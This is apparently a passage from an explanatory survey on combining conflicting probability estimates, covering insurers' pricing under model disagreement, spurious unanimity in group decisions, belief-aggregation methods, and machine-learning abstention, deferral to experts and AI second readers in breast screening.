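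Insurers usually average the hurricane models, giving more weight to those that better reproduce past storms. But usable records of hurricane frequency cover at most 120 years, while the British regulator expects insurers to hold enough money to fail no more than once in 200 years. Different scoring rules can also favor different models. Insurers told researchers that they sometimes raise the average for safety but have no principled way to decide by how much.

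The paper's worked example uses ten invented models to estimate the chance that a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. One contract pays $100,000 if one does. The insurer must charge at least the expected payout plus $5,000 for the capital it has to hold. The first probability range contains only the highest-scoring model's estimate, 0.70%, and each wider range adds the estimate from the next best model. Ranges built from up to four models count as low confidence, those from five to eight as medium, and those from nine or ten as high.

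| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Weighted average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |
| Confidence approach, low | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Confidence approach, medium | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Confidence approach, high | 0.91% | $5,910 |

The paper chooses the medium level because the contract is the insurer's whole business but no lives are at risk. The narrowest medium range is 0.68% to 0.76%, and maxmin uses the upper end. This price is $40 above the averaging price and $680 below the doubled one. The prices for the low and high levels come from the same figures. At low stakes, the approach gives a lower price than averaging does, so it does not always add caution.

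This method improves on doubling because the insurer can apply the same levels and the same attitude to caution to many decisions. The example does not show that $5,760 is the right price, and nobody has tested these prices against actual losses. Someone must also judge where one level ends and the next begins. The paper first put the eighth model at the start of the high level, then moved it to medium because the model had been built for another region and the modellers did not want a decision to depend on it.

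Models can also share errors, so the right probability may lie outside the range of their estimates. According to the paper, if the models are unreliable enough, even their full range deserves only low confidence, and a high-stakes decision needs a wider range than they can supply. The paper also cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which already allows for this in some of its projections by giving a range that covers 90% of model results a probability of more than 66%, rather than more than 90%.

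### Agreement for opposite reasons

The homeowner uses the experts' probabilities but her own values. When a group decides together, its members may differ in both their probabilities and their values, and these differences can offset each other so that everyone prefers the same option. Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people agree for conflicting reasons.

In Mongin's example, a poor country considers building a bridge to a richer neighbor. One group wants foreign trade to end the traditional way of life and expects the bridge to do this. The other group wants to preserve that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience, so both groups want the bridge. Suppose each group values the result it wants at +10 and the other result at −10, and believes the bridge has an 80% chance of bringing the result it wants. Each group then values the bridge at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2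 × 10 = 6. But whichever result follows, one group gains 10 and the other loses 10, so their total gain is zero. Mongin argues that this unanimous preference gives an outside organization no reason to build the bridge.

Examples like this one underlie several impossibility theorems. Suppose a planner maximizes expected utility and must adopt every preference that all members of a group share. If the members have different probabilities and sufficiently different values, the planner has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. A stronger version also requires the planner to favor one option over another when some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent. In that version, no planner can meet all of the requirements.

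Allowing people to hold ranges of probabilities helps only a little. In earlier work, the planner could give every person some weight if all the ranges shared at least one probability. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025), people can also regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. Person i gives each probability p a score cᵢ(p), which is zero for the most plausible and higher for the less plausible. That person considers option f at least as good as option g if, for every p, the expected utility of f plus cᵢ(p) is at least the expected utility of g.

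Nakamura assumes that each member cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent. If the planner gives member i a weight of αᵢ and respects every unanimous preference, the planner's own scores must satisfy

c₀(p) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(p)

for every member and every p. The planner must give at least one probability a score of zero, so every member with a positive weight must give that same probability a score of zero too. If one member considers 15% the most plausible and another considers 16% the most plausible, the planner has to ignore one of them completely, however similar their views are otherwise.

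The theorem is a stronger argument for rejecting some unanimous preferences than for ignoring people's preferences altogether. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require the planner to follow unanimous preferences only when members agree on the relevant probabilities. The planner can then use a weighted average of the members' probabilities and a weighted combination of their values. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that even this restricted requirement can conflict with what everyone would prefer after sharing their private information. In the urn example, both people who drew white would bet against an even total until they compared their draws.

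Spurious unanimity can also occur when people agree on a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. In one future, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Keeping the present policy gives both zero. Both put the chance of the first future between 20% and 80%.

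Ann gives one of two possible futures a probability of 80%, and Bob gives it 20%. Each expects to gain 10 from the reform, so neither is willing to say that the present policy is at least as good. If society must respect their shared unwillingness, it cannot say that the present policy is at least as good either, even though the reform causes a combined loss of 40 in both futures.

### Compromising less on confident beliefs

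Experts can also agree spuriously on a probability. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) describes two central bank committee members considering a rise in interest rates. Laura is an expert on the labor market and Ray on real estate. The table shows the probabilities they give that the rise would do little harm to the labor market, to real estate, and to both. The last two rows combine their views.

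| | Labor market | Real estate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Hill's method, more weight on each person's specialty | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Laura and Ray both give a probability of 9%, so a linear pool of their estimates is also 9%, whatever the weights. But Laura's estimate comes from her pessimism about real estate and Ray's from his pessimism about the labor market, and in each case that is the sector they know less about.

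In Hill's account, each person's beliefs form a series of wider and wider sets of probabilities, as in the confidence approach. If the narrowest sets do not overlap, each person gives up the beliefs they hold with least confidence until some probabilities are acceptable to both. They therefore compromise less on the beliefs they hold more confidently. In one version, the combined probabilities minimize

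Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢⱼ)²

where pᵢⱼ is person i's probability for issue j, pⱼ is the combined probability, and wᵢⱼ measures the confidence in person i's view of that issue. A large weight makes it costly to move away from that person's estimate. If each person has the same weight on every issue, the result is an ordinary linear pool.

The last row of the table gives each person a weight of 0.75 on their own specialty, 0.25 on the other's, and almost none on the joint question. The labor market then has a 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% chance of escaping serious harm, and real estate also has a 70% chance. The chance that both escape must therefore be at least 70% + 70% − 100% = 40%. The method gives 40% because it is the closest possible value to the 9% that both people gave. If the committee would raise rates only when the chance that both escape is above 30%, the linear pool and Hill's method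 lead to opposite decisions.

The method solves a problem that no single weight per person can solve, but it needs much more information. In Hill's method, either the experts or the person combining their views must judge how confident each expert is, or deserves to be, on each issue. If Laura's reputation as a labor expert is undeserved, giving her extra weight makes the result worse. The 40% is only the lowest value consistent with the other two probabilities. If the effects on the two sectors were independent, it would be 49%. Hill's results are mathematical, so whether the method improves real forecasts remains to be tested.

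### How insurers and students respond

How people respond to conflicting estimates is a separate question from how they should respond. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries. They charged higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known, and charged more when experts gave different precise probabilities (conflict) than when experts agreed on a range (imprecision).

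Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, ran a similar experiment with 80 insurance professionals in the United States. Each imagined insuring homes against $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or hurricane, with advice from two modeling firms. In the known-risk version, both firms estimated a 1% chance of damage. In the imprecise version, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the conflict version, one said 0.5% and the other 2%. The table gives the geometric mean of the premiums for a one-year contract, before administrative costs.

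| Hazard | Known risk | Imprecision | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Premiums were 25% higher for imprecision and 30% higher for conflict than for known risk. The difference between conflict and imprecision was not statistically significant overall. For fire, it was barely significant and in the opposite direction to the French result.

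The insurers may have been less averse to uncertainty than these figures suggest. The known risk of 1% is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but their ordinary average is 1.25%. An insurer who averaged the two estimates would expect to pay out $1,250 instead of $1,000, and could charge 25% more without being averse to uncertainty. The premiums exceeded these expected payouts by 28% for both known risk and imprecision, and by 33% for conflict.

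Cabantous and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the expected payout from each premium, and still found significantly larger margins under both imprecision and conflict. But they subtracted $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin is about $860 for imprecision and $820 for conflict, compared with $630 for known risk. Some aversion to uncertainty therefore seems to remain in dollar terms, though less than they reported.

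The researchers had expected insurers to charge more under conflict because disagreement would make the modeling firms look less competent. For fire, all the insurers considered the firms competent when both gave a probability of 1%, while 79% of insurers did under imprecision and 60% did under conflict. Yet fire was the only hazard for which insurers charged less under conflict than under imprecision, so distrust of the firms cannot fully explain the prices.

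Students in two laboratory experiments also judged imprecision worse than conflict when the probability was low. In the first, 61 engineering students in Paris considered a possible loss of €1,000. When two experts both put the chance at 10%, the students on average treated the risk as equal to a sure loss of €146. The average rose to €221 when both experts gave a range of 0% to 20%, but fell to €102 when one said 0% and the other 20%. In the second, 63 students in Rotterdam also judged imprecision worse than conflict when the risk was about 10%.

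One possible reason is that the students gave more weight to an expert who said 0% because that expert sounded certain. The results at high probabilities fit this explanation. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the Rotterdam students judged the chance to be slightly above the 90% average. The modeling firms in the American study said 0.5% and 2%, so neither claimed to be certain. This could explain part of the difference between the studies, but the students were also not professionals, and their choices were hypothetical.

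## Abstaining and asking for another opinion

A model that classifies photographs of moles as benign or malignant can withhold its answer on a case and refer it to a doctor. A referral, like the flood survey in the previous section, is worthwhile only if it could lead to a better decision.

### When to withhold an answer

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 100 and a referral costs 10. If the model gives its top diagnosis a probability p, answering has an expected cost of 100(1 − p). This exceeds 10 when p is below 90%, so the model should refer those cases and answer the rest. In general, if c is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error, the model should refer when

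1 − p > c

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognize printed characters. For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, the model answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and refers the question otherwise. If c is 0.5 or more, the model never refers, because its best guess is wrong at most half the time.

The cost of a referral should include the doctor's own mistakes. A referral cost of 10 might consist of 6 for the appointment and 4 for a 4% chance that the doctor makes an error costing 100. Different errors can also have different costs. If missing a melanoma costs 100, an unnecessary operation costs 20 and a referral costs 5, the model should clear the patient when the risk of melanoma is below 5%, recommend the operation when it is above 75%, and refer everyone else.

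*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. Small errors often do no harm, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, since both are above 80%.

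Distribution shift can cause larger errors. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and the model is now right only 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 97%. With the original costs, it should now refer every case with stated confidence below 97%, instead of below 90%. If a quarter of patients fall between the two thresholds and the model is right about 80% of them, answering costs an average of 20 for each of these patients, while a referral costs 10. Keeping the old threshold therefore adds an average of 2.5 per patient across all patients. An underconfident model makes unnecessary referrals. Finding the new threshold requires labelled cases from the new scanner.

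Moving the threshold does not help if the model's confidence ranks the cases in the wrong order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares models with an ideal one that answers all the cases it would get right before any it would get wrong. If a model is right about 80% of all cases, it could answer 80% of them without a mistake with ideal ordering, or 90% with 89% accuracy.

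In their tests on small photographs, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but hardly brought the models closer to this ideal, because it barely changes which cases have the highest confidence. Deep ensembles came closer because averaging their members' predictions reorders the cases. The models fell further short of the ideal on more heavily corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital.

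In theory, abstaining can protect against even severe covariate shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes PQ learning, a framework that uses labelled cases from the old population and unlabelled cases from the new one. The goal is to make few errors on the new cases and refer few of the old ones. PQ learning does not limit referrals on the new cases, so if the new patients are very different, a model may refer nearly all of them. It also cannot detect concept shift, because the new cases are unlabelled.

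### Answering only when retrained copies agree

A bank that retrains its credit model with a new random seed may reject an applicant whom the old copy would have accepted. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, propose answering only when such accidents of training are unlikely to matter. A selective ensemble works as follows:

1. Train n copies of the model with different random seeds.
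2. For each case, count the votes for the two most common labels.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both labels were equally likely to get each vote.
4. Give the leading label if this probability is at most α, usually 5%, and abstain otherwise.

To pass the test on a yes-or-no question, ten copies must split at least 9 to 1, and twenty must split at least 15 to 5. Five copies can never pass, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% chance of arising from fair coin flips.

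The guarantee is that, for any case, the ensemble has at most an α chance of giving a label other than the one most copies would choose if infinitely many could be trained. Therefore, if the ensemble abstains on a share β of cases, two separately trained ensembles produce different outputs on at most a share 2(α + β) of all cases, counting an abstention as an output.

The table gives results for four of the seven datasets. The second column shows how often at least two of 24 single models disagreed. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy and abstention rates.

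| Task | Single models disagree | Abstentions, 10 copies | Abstentions, 20 copies | Accuracy when answering, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 57% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 80% |
| Income | 9% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 85% |
| Warfarin dose | 10% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 69% |
| Epileptic seizures | 6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 98% |

No two ensembles of ten or more retrained copies of a model gave conflicting answers to any test case. But on cases involving warfarin, a blood thinner, the ensemble answered 97% and got almost a third of those wrong. The ensemble has at most a 5% chance of departing from the answer that retrained copies usually give, but that usual answer may be wrong.

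A selective ensemble also ignores how confident each copy is. If all twenty copies give a diagnosis a probability of 55%, the vote is unanimous and the ensemble answers, while Chow's rule with a 90% threshold would refer the patient. A selective ensemble is useful for avoiding arbitrary differences between applicants, but it needs a separate check on accuracy.

### Predicting which patients will divide doctors

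A hospital could also look for cases where doctors are likely to disagree. It could train a classifier on doctors' diagnoses and use the quadratic uncertainty of its forecast, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², as the chance that two doctors disagree. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, instead trained a model to predict disagreement directly.

The two approaches give different results when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical scans, but their medical histories lead every doctor to call the first group ill and the second group healthy. A classifier given only the scan assigns each patient a 50% chance of an "ill" diagnosis, which implies that two doctors would disagree half the time. A model trained directly on disagreement would learn to predict zero, which is correct because the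 doctors never disagree. Raghu and colleagues prove that the classifier's error in estimating disagreement equals the variance of the doctors' vote shares among patients with the same model input, summed over the diagnoses. In this example, the error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Both approaches were tested on photographs of the retina, which doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for eye damage caused by diabetes. On more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist. When one high-disagreement image and one low-disagreement image were picked at random, the direct model gave the high-disagreement image the higher score 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best classifier. The direct model also did better on artificially blurred photographs where it had all the relevant information, so hidden medical histories are not the only reason for its advantage.

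For a smaller set of images, three doctors reached a consensus grade through discussion. The direct model was slightly better than the classifier at identifying images where most individual grades differed from this consensus (81.0% against 79.0%). It ranked images by their likely distance from the consensus about as well as five doctors' individual grades did, while the classifier did about as well as four. This makes the direct model useful for deciding who gets a second opinion. However, the consensus grade is itself an opinion, and the model cannot find cases where all the doctors would make the same mistake.

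### Learning whom to ask

Low confidence is a poor reason to refer a case if the doctor would do no better. If a model gives its diagnosis a 60% probability and the available doctor is right in about 55% of such cases, the case should stay with the model. If the model gives its diagnosis a 90% probability and the doctor is right in 97% of such cases, referring the case improves accuracy.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule is to pass a case to a second source when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty for asking. A limit on the number of referrals works like a higher penalty. They find that a simple confidence threshold can fail when the second source is a specialist who is good at only some cases, when labels are so noisy that nobody can do well, or when the data shift. The threshold works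 best when the second source is about equally accurate on every case.

Learning to defer trains a system to decide whether to answer a case itself or pass it to an expert. The training data contain the correct label and the expert's answer for each case. The network has one output for each label and an extra one for "defer". Training raises the defer output on cases the expert got right. For a new case, the system defers if the defer output is at least as high as every other output. With several experts, the network has a defer output for each, and the system follows whichever output is highest.

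In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the usual training method can get worse when experts are added, even though the system can in principle ignore them. The method treats the correct label and every expert who was right as correct answers, and splits the probability among them. Suppose the likeliest label has a 90% chance of being correct, the only alternative has 10%, and each expert is right 80% of the time. The two labels' shares are 50% and 6% with one expert, but 10% and 1% with ten, which makes it harder for the network to learn which label is better.

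The proposed remedy counts only one expert per training case, the one the network currently scores highest among those who were right. The table gives the whole system's error rate for the versions trained with log loss.

| Data | Number of experts | Usual method | One expert per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated dog experts | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone, real experts | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
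| | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang, real experts | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The remedy helped in all three cases with many experts, but on Chaoyang the error rate still rose as the number of experts grew. Training also requires many expert answers, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that most methods leave out the cost of collecting them.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids this joint training by using conformal sets. If a patient's set contains eczema and psoriasis, the system picks the expert with the best record at telling those two apart. But it counts only past cases where both the expert's answer and the correct label are in the set. Suppose an expert saw 20 patients with eczema or psoriasis, diagnosed 8 correctly, confused the two conditions in 2, and diagnosed something else in 10. The expert would score 80% despite diagnosing only 40%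 of these patients correctly.

### When the expert changes

These methods usually assume that an expert's accuracy on a given type of case stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system takes into account the expert's position in a sequence of cases and, where available, whether the expert's recent answers were right.

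They tested it on sequences of 50 photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy dropped most sharply, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for ordinary learning to defer. For the other two, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

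Most of the improvement came from learning when the expert's accuracy usually drops. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the system gets feedback only on cases it hands over, so if it stops asking a tired expert, it may not detect when the expert recovers. The tests also kept the task unchanged, so they don't show what happens when the expert and the patients change together.

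Experts must also have time to answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the harder problem of deferring to experts who have a backlog and whose feedback arrives late. A rule that ignores queues could send every difficult case to the best doctor, whose patients would then wait longest.

### A large test of arbitration

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests, others arbitrate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a Google AI system replaces the second reader. The study used past mammograms from two London centers, one of which also arbitrates when both readers favor recall. After exclusions, it covered 45,602 women, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases.

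The share of women whose readings went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one center and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Even so, the researchers estimate that total reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Final accuracy was about the same as with two human readers.

The study also followed the women for more than three years, so it could count cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. For each type, the table shows the share that at least one of the two original readers flagged and the share still recalled after arbitration.

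| Cancers found | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI flagged many cancers years early, but arbitration removed most of this advantage. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls and 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, so their rejections were right far more often than wrong. In 36 of the 84 overruled recalls where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, which gave the arbitrators little reason to accept the recall.

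One manufacturer's machines supplied only 0.9% of the AI's training images. On images from those machines, the percentage of cancers detected was 5.7 points lower with the human and AI combination than with two humans. This group included only 35 cancers, so the difference may be due to chance.

### When another opinion can settle the matter

Another opinion can settle a disagreement if it brings new evidence, a skill the first sources lack, or a correction they can check. If two doctors disagree about a photograph of a mole, a biopsy can show whether the mole is malignant, but a third doctor who looks at the same photograph may only make the vote two against one. If content moderators are divided over a joke, one more vote only slightly changes the share on each side.

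Sources may also agree on the facts but require different amounts of evidence. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a system in which language models play medical specialists. Two of them rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, a breast inflammation, because the patient had no abscess or signs of wider illness. The third accepted it because it considered redness and swelling enough for an early case. The model acting as senior doctor agreed with the third because the missing signs belong to a later stage. A majority vote would have rejected the diagnosis, and adding more votes would not have shown that the dispute was over how much evidence to require.

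In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a judge model had to decide between two language models that disagreed. When the two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating, the weakest judges' results improved by 6.3% on average, but the results of two stronger groups of judges got 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

Some disagreements don't need settling. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior blood specialist reviewed disagreements between two annotators and separated those that would change a patient's care from those that would not. A system with few experts available should send them the disagreements that would change care.

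If a disagreement affects the decision and nobody can settle it in time, the system should report the range of estimates, the reasons behind them, and the threshold at which the choice changes. Suppose two dermatologists put the chance that a mole is melanoma at 3% and 12%, and a biopsy is worthwhile above 5%. Their average of 7.5% favors a biopsy but hides that one of them would advise against it. A more useful report would add that both worked from the same photograph, and that one saw an irregular border where the other saw a shadow. The patient's doctor could then look at the mole under better light, which is more likely to resolve the question than a third opinion on the photograph.
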